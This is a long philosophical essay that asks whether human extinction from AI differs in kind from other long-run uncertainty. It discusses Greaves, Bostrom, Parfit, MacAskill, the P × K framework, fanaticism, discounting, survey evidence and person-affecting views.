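# Is AI extinction risk different in kind from ordinary uncertainty about the long run?

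## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers and economists who study the survival of humanity worry mainly about dangers humans create: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The fear about AI is that people will build systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems the aims they intended, and lose control of them, which could lead to human extinction. People have long debated how likely this is. A separate debate assumes there is some chance of it and asks how that chance compares with everything else nobody knows about the distant future.

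One side of this dispute says that extinction caused by AI is unlike any other unknown because nobody would be left to put things right, as people can after a bad law or a lost war. On this view, any plan for the long run has to begin by keeping humanity alive. The other side replies that even with a correct forecast of AI for the next few years, we would not know which of today's actions make the world better a thousand years from now, or whether humanity's survival would itself turn out well.

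Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, took the first person's side in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture. He said that governments can repeal a bad policy and recessions end, but losing the species for good "differs in kind" from temporary losses of welfare, however large. His claim is fairly easy to accept because it compares extinction only with temporary losses. Much of the disagreement is about whether extinction also differs in kind from other lasting losses, and from effects whose direction nobody can work out.

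The first person has treated two arguments as one. The foreclosure argument is that extinction is special because it removes all the value humanity's future could have had. The starting-point argument is that humanity must first stay alive because every good future we could shape depends on it. A common version of this second argument relies on option value, the extra worth of leaving a choice to people who will know more. The reply relies on what philosophers call cluelessness, the lack of adequate grounds to judge whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad.

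### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all humans, with no successors we would count as human. This definition leaves open whether AI systems would keep running afterwards. That needs to be stated each time, because a world with running AI systems but no people may differ greatly in value from a world with neither.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) of outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted them with endurable disasters, such as a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover.

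Extinction is easily confused with the wider term, existential catastrophe. Leigh's lecture presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate as a one-in-six chance of human extinction over the coming century. But Ord's figure covers all existential catastrophes, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The philosophers MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe could happen without extinction if a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) took control and created a future of almost no value, but kept some humans around, much as we conserve giant pandas. Humans could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe if something else of great value carried on after us. Counting every human extinction as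 an existential catastrophe therefore assumes that any AI that remained would not make up most of the loss.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers possible definitions of the term and finds problems with each of the simple ones. "The extinction of the human species" is inadequate because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. The species boundary also shouldn't matter in itself, since an impartial observer need not see a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into a new species, or if AI with our intelligence and capacity for wellbeing replaced us. Greaves amends the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but this leaves out cases that seem about as bad, such as survivors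 of a nuclear war who never rise above subsistence or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

Bostrom and Ord cover those cases by referring to lost potential, but the term is ambiguous. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future remains open, but the takeover should clearly count as an existential catastrophe because it makes a good future less likely. Greaves therefore defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently reduces humanity's expected value by a large fraction. She measures that fraction against a baseline in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly, and she deliberately leaves "large" imprecise, so the threshold could be 50% or 90%.

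Greaves uses "brings about" to mean what an event would cause, and sets aside what it would merely be evidence for. To see why, suppose AI lets a dictatorship entrench itself permanently, but only the inner circle knows and the public finds out years later. The public would lose hope only when it found out, although the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

She also grants that her approach picks out very bad events only if early extinction would be enormously bad, because it uses the badness of early extinction as its standard. Nobody can therefore use the definition to show that early extinction would be that bad.

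### Expected value, P and K

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 90. The probabilities can represent a person's own confidence, the confidence that the evidence supports, or objective chances like that of a fair coin landing heads. Greaves prefers the second interpretation but does not claim to have a conclusive argument for it.

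There may be no such sum for the whole future of humanity. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives the endless series 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. These terms can be made to add up to any total by changing their order, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the very distant future plausibly has a similar shape. If it does, then people who count all lives equally whenever they occur, add up their value and rank actions by expected value alone can never say that one real action is better than another. He thinks a stronger theory may make the comparisons possible again. The formulas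 below work only if some such theory succeeds or if our evidence about the future doesn't have this shape.

MacAskill and Assadi write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if we avoid it. In full:

Expected value of the future = P × K + (1 − P) × (expected value of the future after a catastrophe)

If the future after a catastrophe counts as zero, the second term drops out:

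Expected value of the future = P × K

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, arrives at the same product in different notation. It measures value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, so the total extinction of Earth-originating life has a value of zero by definition, and it gives the best feasible future a value of 1. Assigning zero to a future under misaligned AI is a stronger assumption. Forethought concedes that on many views such a future would very probably not be worth exactly zero, so it counts as a catastrophe any outcome that is nearly certain to end up within a tenth of a percentage point of zero.

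In Forethought's illustrative figures, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe (P) and, if it does, achieves on average 10% of what it could (K). The product is 0.08. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising K by one percentage point adds 0.008, eight times as much. These figures are guesses chosen to show how the formula behaves, and they aren't evidence about whether P or K is easier to raise.

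Most actions could shift both numbers. MacAskill and Assadi therefore split an action's effect into two parts, with the subscript x for the action and b for a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money:

Gain from the action = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The left-hand part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part is the gain from making the surviving future better. If an action raises P from 80% to 82% and K from 10% to 11%, the two parts are 0.002 and 0.0082. Their sum, 0.0102, is the whole rise from 0.08 to 0.0902.

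This argument favours survival only if K is positive, as Forethought assumes. If K were negative, meaning that the average surviving future was worse than nothing, raising P would make matters worse. The second person in the exchange, who doubts that survival turns out well, is questioning whether K is positive.

The other caution is that P and K may be correlated. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a K of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a K of 1%. On average the risk is 20% and K is 10%, as before. Now suppose we learn that we have just averted a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that we live in the badly run world rises from 50% to 95%, and the expected value of the future we saved falls from 10% to 1.9%. Forethought admits that some considerations point the other way, so the example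 shows that survival may be worth less than it seems but doesn't estimate how much less.

### Ordinary long-run uncertainty

Ordinary uncertainty about the long run is uncertainty about the distant effects of nearly everything people do. Suppose a parliament raises the school-leaving age by a year. Officials can forecast the cost of extra teachers and make a fair guess at the effect on wages. But the law also changes where many teenagers spend their days, and so whom they meet, whom they marry and which children they have. Those children then make choices of their own. Two centuries later, the law has affected almost everyone in the country, and nobody could have predicted whether its overall effect would be good.

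Much smaller acts have the same feature. Greaves describes a case in which helping a stranger across the road changes who is later born and, a century later, leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Refusing to help could just as easily have had that result, so the possibility is no reason to refuse. Wilkinson describes a date after which we have no specific predictions about valuable events. He leaves open whether it is a billion years away or only a thousand.

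Nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction, and Leigh accepts that an insurer's methods are poorly suited to estimating the probabilities of such events. But if it does happen, at least one consequence a thousand years later seems clear: there will be no humans. By contrast, we know that the school-leaving law passed, but we cannot tell what effects it will have had by then.

### What "different in kind" can mean

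People who call extinction different in kind may mean that we would lose far more than in a catastrophe just short of it, that the loss is permanent, that we can foresee its effect but not other long-run effects, or that preventing it should take priority over everything else. Each claim needs its own argument, because each can be true when the others are false.

The jump in size shows up in the formula that Leigh borrows from welfare economics:

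W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here W is the welfare of society over all future time and E marks an expected value. The term u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts later wellbeing, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers c_t for some years, whereas extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently and so removes all later wellbeing from the sum. How much worse that makes extinction depends on whether the sum should include the wellbeing of people who would otherwise have come into existence, and on the value chosen for ρ. The formula settles neither. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now. At that rate, the far future hardly affects the sum.

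The permanence of a loss is separate from its size. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, after which they die childless and life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss is as large as the loss from extinction, but it is over by 2200. The loss of a language when its last speaker dies is permanent but much smaller than the loss from extinction. Permanence distinguishes extinction from a recession, but not from a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Anyone who claims that permanence makes extinction unique has to show that such regimes, and other lasting changes, would fade in time.

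A claim about foresight is more about our knowledge than about the event. On this view, the effects of a school-leaving law become impossible to predict over time, while the effect of preventing extinction remains predictable. This sense of "different in kind" answers the second person's reply most directly, but it has two requirements. First, preventing extinction this century must make a difference that later events do not cancel, since humanity might die out soon afterwards anyway. Second, we must be able to tell that the difference is for the better. "There will be people" is a forecast about who exists, and it does not settle K.

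Priority is the most ambitious of the four claims. Its best-known form is Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It does not follow from the other three. A loss could be the largest possible, permanent and easy to foresee, but if nobody could make it less likely, effort would do more good elsewhere. Even where we can make it less likely, priority depends on what the same effort would do for K. The starting-point argument, that we must first stay alive and then improve things, is meant to avoid this comparison. But even if we accept that order, we still have to decide when to shift effort from survival to improvement.

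## The argument from lost future value

The foreclosure argument is about the size of the loss. The deaths alone would make extinction dreadful, but people who think it special usually regard the deaths as the smaller part of what we would lose. They reason as follows:

1. If humanity survives, its future could contain a vast amount of value.
2. Extinction would remove all of that value.
3. When value that would otherwise have existed fails to come about, that counts as a loss.
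4. So extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves.

Beckstead, Singer and Wage illustrate the argument with Toba, a huge volcanic eruption in prehistoric Indonesia. If it had wiped out humanity, the victims would have suffered terribly. But the world would also have missed about 3,000 generations, 100 billion lives and everything people have achieved since, and they say the deaths would seem trivial by comparison. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Unlike in an extinction, others will outlive them.

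The word "could" in the opening premise is too weak to support the conclusion. A lottery ticket could be worth millions, but nobody should pay millions for it. The argument works only if K, the expected value of the future if we avoid catastrophe, is large and positive. Mogensen points out that well-known defenders of survival make a weaker claim. Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Ord described his subject as "potential, not prophecy".

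The other premises can also be disputed. Extinction removes all future value only if nothing of comparable value continues without us, which is less obvious if AI causes the extinction than if an asteroid does. People who hold person-affecting views deny that it is a loss if future people never come to exist.

It is also unclear what extinction should be compared with. Mogensen considers the objection that if a particular disaster hadn't killed everyone this year, the same cause would probably have done so a little later, so almost nothing is lost if extinction happens in any given year. Ordinary deaths raise the same puzzle. If a young woman steps in front of a bus and dies, we could imagine instead that she survived with terrible injuries and died a few weeks later, but few people would conclude that she lost only those weeks. For humanity, Mogensen assumes survival up to some chosen date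 and then asks how well things can be expected to go from there, given all the later risks.

Some people reach a similar conclusion without counting future lives. Mogensen mentions philosophers who think we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity, so extinction would be a special loss even if the future were short. But their view gives no reason to think the loss would be astronomical, so the numbers below matter only to people who accept the argument from future value.

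### How large the future could be

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. They support this partly by estimating how many people are still to come. How long our species has already lasted suggests that, if natural causes were the only threat, we would survive at least another 87,000 years on average. Related species lasted around a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion. They also borrow six scenarios from Newberry, three of which include "digital life", meaning conscious minds that run on computers.

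| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Even someone who finds the larger figures far-fetched can't easily ignore them, because the expected number of future lives is an average over all the possibilities. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects 10¹⁴ lives then allows a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises a hundredfold. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way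 adds at least 10³² lives. The expected number therefore depends mostly on the scenarios we know least about.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. He guessed that most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

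Most people would be right if only the number of deaths mattered. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would leave no one to do so. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, he reasoned that killing the last 1% would destroy humanity's entire future and all the happiness it might have contained.

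Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, reads Parfit's reasons differently. He notes that the passage comes from a discussion of progress in moral philosophy, and he takes Parfit's main concern to be that humanity would never find out what is right and wrong. Parfit also considers the view that the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress matter most, and that these lie in future centuries. Someone who cares about those achievements can agree with Parfit without adding up anyone's happiness. Coghlan would add law, medicine and architecture to the list, among other things.

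Parfit's judgement is right only if the 80 million survivors of the 99% war would probably rebuild, assuming that peace would lead to another 10¹⁴ lives (the smallest figure in the table) and that a death and a missing future life count equally. If their chance of rebuilding is 90%, the war reduces the expected number of future lives by about 10¹³, and killing the survivors too reduces it by another 9 × 10¹³, which is nine times as much. If their chance is 50%, the two losses are almost equal. If it is 10%, most people's answer is correct, because the 99% war causes most of the loss.

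Late in life, Parfit went beyond comparing outcomes and wrote that what matters most now is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival (Parfit 2017). A judgement about which outcome is worst is not enough to support that claim, because the claim is about what to do.

### From vast stakes to small reductions in risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) is the best-known attempt to supply the missing step. It begins by arguing for settling space quickly, because stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, and each year of delay wastes some of it.

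Bostrom bases his estimate of the waste on the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumes that future technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Together, the stars could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. His more cautious estimate leaves out simulated minds and allows 10 billion biological people for each star, but a second's delay still loses more than 10¹³ lives.

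Bostrom argues that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, even given these figures, because a delay loses only a small fraction of the future whereas extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of even one billion years is 10 million years. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years, far longer than any delay we could realistically cause. He concludes that for utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

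(The phrase has drifted since. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use it for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.)

Bostrom's argument needs several assumptions. The future lives have to be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption because people generally think that of lives today. A person's welfare also can't count for less because many others are happy, or because it comes later. He thinks these last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat without changing the result, and that the exact numbers hardly matter as long as they are huge. The step from "maximise expected value" to "minimise existential risk" matters more, because it leaves out everything we might do to raise K.

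To get from stakes to action, the argument multiplies the reduction in the probability of extinction by the number of lives that depend on it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If that catastrophe is extinction and the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the spending saves a billion lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria nets save a life for around $4,000, so $1 billion spent on nets would save about 250,000 people, and the AI project would save 4,000 times as many in expectation.

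If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, though, it saves just 80,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets. Its whole advantage comes from people who don't exist yet. That advantage also depends on humanity going on to have that long future, which the philosopher David Thorstad's model of continuing risk calls into question.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Many people find the comparison with malaria nets hard to accept. The nets will almost certainly save a great many people, while the AI project has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of preventing nothing. The same reasoning also applies to far smaller probabilities. If the future holds 10³⁶ lives, reducing the risk by one in 10³⁰ is worth a million lives in expectation, and it's hard to say what a probability that small means. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations, however small the probability,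 "fanaticism" or "recklessness".

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why the problem is hard to avoid. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, for 100 years with probability 0.999². After 50,000 such swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die without gaining any time.

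Every swap made the prize ten times larger and the chance of winning only 0.1% smaller, yet the whole series seems crazy. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** a theory tells you to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- **Timidity:** a theory sometimes lets you refuse a prize of any size in order to avoid a tiny drop in your chance of winning.
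- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, then at every stage some larger prize makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it. Enough of these stages lead from certainty to any probability, however small. If "better than" is transitive, the final long shot must be better than the original sure thing, which makes the theory reckless.

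Expected value theory is reckless whenever there is no upper limit on how valuable a prize can be, and simply adding up good lives sets no such limit. A reckless person would prefer an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, however certain. We could avoid recklessness by setting a limit, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. But then the theory is timid, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that this also leads to strange results. For example, what we ought to do now could depend on events in remote parts of the universe that we can't affect.

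Philosophers disagree about how much these arguments prove. According to *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), the general principle behind Beckstead and Thomas's complaint about remote events is inconsistent with fanaticism. The complaint therefore can't simply count in fanaticism's favour, although the paper accepts that some arguments for fanaticism can be repaired. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory is a tool that breaks when the values are huge, and that we can then do without it, as people have for most of history. That seems reasonable for the devil's last ticket, but it's less helpful in the middle of the series, where nobody can say exactly when the theory stops working.

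Greaves and MacAskill treat fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, so perhaps we should accept it, and that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the problem to arise.

This second reply is particularly natural in the case of AI. In his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, Leigh cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey used three different wordings to ask about the risk of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of the researchers put the risk above 10%. Leigh also mentions a collection of estimates from researchers and industry figures that runs from zero to 20%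 or more. Such estimates may be flawed, but the survey medians are far above one in 10²¹.

These estimates are still opinions, and the survey question combined extinction with outcomes in which people survive. The bigger difficulty is that the multiplication uses the amount by which an action changes the risk, not the total risk. An international programme that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, and supporting it on those odds is no more fanatical than wearing a seatbelt. But one person's donation to that programme might change the risk by only one part in a billion. One reply is that donors should judge the programme as a whole, since it is made up of contributions like theirs. This works only if the programme would noticeably lower the risk, which a survey about the level of risk can't establish.

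Estimates of the size of the future can also depend on small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% but gets most of K from a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way is still relying on an unlikely outcome. The argument is more secure with the smallest figure, 10¹⁴ lives, which doesn't require space settlement or digital minds. A one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk would then save 10¹¹ lives in expectation.

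### Leigh's survival term

Much of this fits into the welfare formula given earlier, where extinction permanently changes the survival term S_t from 1 to 0. Leigh argues that extinction differs from a recession in structure as well as size, because it eliminates what economists call the continuation value, the value of everything that would have come afterwards.

A simple example shows how much depends on the discount rate. Suppose society normally enjoys one unit of wellbeing a year, indefinitely. In a deep slump, wellbeing falls by half for 20 years and then recovers completely. In an extinction, it falls to zero today and stays there. With a discount rate ρ, the two losses are:

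Loss from the slump = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−20ρ)) / ρ

Loss from extinction = 1 / ρ

| | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the slump | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Loss from extinction | 20 | 1,000 |
| Extinction relative to the slump | about 3 times | about 101 times |
| Share of the extinction loss more than a century away | 0.7% | 90% |

At a 5% discount rate, the end of humanity is about as bad as three bad slumps, so the chance of extinction would have to be about 32% to match one slump that is certain to happen. The survival term still falls to zero and stays there, but discounting has already removed nearly all the value after the first century. At a 0.1% rate, later centuries make up most of the sum, and a 1% chance of extinction is slightly worse than the certain slump.

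Economists often use discount rates of 3% to 5%. Leigh accepts those rates for comparing streams of income but doubts they make sense for the survival of future generations. I think the example supports him on the structure of the loss, but that structure makes extinction enormously worse only if the discount rate is low. Choosing a low rate is at least as much a moral decision as an economic one.

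The formula also differs from Bostrom's sum in having no separate term for population. If u(c_t) stands for the wellbeing of a typical person, a future with a trillion people is worth no more than one with a billion equally well-off people. The astronomical number of future people affects the result only if u(c_t) stands for everyone's wellbeing added together.

Leigh points out that large spending on safety can be justified even without counting future generations. He cites the economist Charles Jones, who uses the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. For example, paying $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying implies a value of $10 million. Applied only to people now alive, this reasoning supports spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in some versions of Jones's model, and over 8% in his baseline version.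 This is a strong reason to take the risk seriously, but it is based entirely on the deaths of people now alive, so it doesn't support the claim that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves.

### Whether ordinary people agree with Parfit

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. If anything, this should have made participants more likely to share Parfit's view that the second difference is greater, since the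 last step now involves a fifth of all the deaths.

The researchers ran the experiment with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The control version gave only the outcomes. Another replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people without killing them. A "salience" version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and told them that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the "utopia" version, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even after the 80% catastrophe. They also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

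The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, out of those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
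| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit guessed correctly about most people. Schubert and colleagues think the control group answered as it did partly because sympathy for the victims drew attention to the immediate deaths, and partly because people neglected the long run. The results of the zebra version fit the first explanation in both countries. The sterilisation version gives weaker evidence, because the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant in the American sample. Reminding people of the long run led more of them to agree with Parfit in both countries, but a clear majority agreed only when told that the future would be wonderful.

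That pattern fits the premises quite well. People who are told that the future will be vast and good mostly accept that losing it would be worse than the deaths themselves, but they don't assume the future will be good unless told so. In a separate American survey of 183 people, Schubert and colleagues found that participants expected the future to be roughly as good as the present, and that those who expected it to be better thought extinction would be worse.

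One reason for caution is that the salience text comes close to stating Parfit's argument, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Another is that the ranking question removed 34 of the 99 students in the control group but only 15 of the 97 in the utopia group. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to side with Parfit, which suggests he may be right but doesn't establish it.

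*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024, which didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. Between 66% and 70% of participants in the American and Chinese samples called extinction within the next century bad, compared with 78% in the earlier American survey. When Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

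The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median American answer was 30%, although the median American estimate of the actual risk was 5%. In one experiment, first considering a threat to a city of a million people lowered participants' median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But neither this exercise nor 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value changed how participants ranked extinction against other issues. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that participants didn't know how to apply the training to extinction. They also acknowledge that they didn't closely examine whether people care more about those who are alive and suffering now.

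## If people who are never born do not count

A couple who decide against a third child don't seem to have harmed anybody, since there is no child to harm. People who find this obvious often reject the foreclosure argument's premise that it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. They hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

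On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people alive when it happens. It would kill about 8 billion people, most of them long before they would otherwise have died. That would be worse than anything in history, but only in degree, as a war with more deaths is worse than a war with fewer. In Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, one kills 99% of people and the other kills everyone, so their death tolls differ by about 1%. Even that difference could disappear, because the survivors of the first war would have to live in its ruins.

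Many people who hold such views still think it is bad to create lives of terrible suffering. This belief counts slightly in favour of extinction, because extinction would prevent those lives, and the happy lives it would also prevent would not count.

### The non-identity problem

The main objection to person-affecting views comes from choices that affect who will live. Suppose a government has to bury radioactive waste at either a cheap site that will leak in 300 years or an expensive one that never will. Like the school-leaving law, the choice affects who has children with whom, and within 300 years nobody alive under one plan would have existed under the other. The leak from the cheap site kills thousands of people at the age of 40, after good lives. Yet choosing that site isn't worse for them, because otherwise they would never have existed. On a person-affecting view, then, the leak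 gives the government no reason to pay for the safer site, which is very hard to believe. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

An obvious repair is that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one where people are better off is better, whoever they are, while extra happy people still add nothing. This view is no longer strictly person-affecting, but it implies that the leak is bad and still treats extinction as a very large number of deaths. The non-identity problem therefore counts against the strict view, but it doesn't show that extinction is bad because of the people it prevents from existing.

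But the repaired view has its own problem. In the table, one number stands for the wellbeing of people alive now, and another stands for the wellbeing of an equally large group of future people.

| Outcome | People alive now | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | none |
| Ordinary survival | 50 | 60 |
| Survival at a terrible cost to people alive now | 5 | 110 |

Costly survival is better than ordinary survival because it has the same number of people and a higher total (115 against 110). But costly survival isn't better than extinction, since people alive now do equally badly in both and the extra people add no value. Ordinary survival is worse than costly survival, so it can't be better than extinction either. So even the deaths of existing people, which were all we meant to count, don't make extinction worse than ordinary survival.

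John Broome, a philosopher and economist, has raised an objection of this kind, known as the greediness objection because the supposedly neutral extra lives cancel out real harms. We can escape it by comparing any two outcomes only by how they affect the people who exist in both. Extinction is then worse than ordinary survival, as it should be. But ordinary survival is worse than costly survival, which is exactly as good as extinction, so the ranking is circular. Someone who rejects the value of future lives has to accept this circular ranking or find a subtler theory.

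### Caring about survival without adding up lives

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick accepts that we should keep humanity going but doubts that the reason is to maximise the number of happy lives. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Fanciullo explains the idea by comparing humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who properly values such things will be disposed to make sure they survive.

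Frick's view can explain why the last deaths matter so much. Humanity survives the 99% war, badly damaged, but not the war that kills everyone. But it's hard to say how strong a reason final value gives us. We would spend a great deal to save a cathedral from fire, but we wouldn't send people to their deaths for it. If everyone alive preferred not to have children, Frick's argument implies that they would still have some reason to do so, but we can't tell from the comparison with art whether that reason would outweigh their wishes.

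Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from what living people care about. In *The Afterlife*, a set of lectures at Berkeley, he uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He asks us to imagine learning that an asteroid will destroy humanity shortly after our own deaths (the case is set out in teaching notes from Pomona College). We would live just as long as before, but he expects that most of us would despair and that many of our projects would seem pointless. One example is cancer research that might take 50 years to produce a treatment.

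His other case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people stop being able to have children. Nobody dies early, but people lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. Scheffler conjectures that we would react similarly. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We can value things while knowing that we will die, but he thinks we would find doing so much harder if we knew that humanity was about to disappear.

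This is a prediction about psychology, and a novel is weak evidence for it. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that so much would lose its value. Frankfurt pointed out that we care about some things for their own sake, and comfort and pleasure are the simplest examples. Music might be worth playing even if nobody would be around to hear it in a hundred years. If enough such activities kept their value, the last generation could still have good lives, though they might reasonably be sad about what was ending.

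In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) puts less weight than before on how people would react, and gives reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. Roughly, we love humanity, our own lives go better if it continues, we want the things we value to last, and we depend on future generations as they depend on us. In her review, Greaves says his main objection to the broadly utilitarian account is that it traces our motives for caring about the future to moral duty and sympathy. His own reasons belong to people who already exist, so someone with a person-affecting view can accept many of them. They also make the quality of the future matter, because he thinks we want the generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish.

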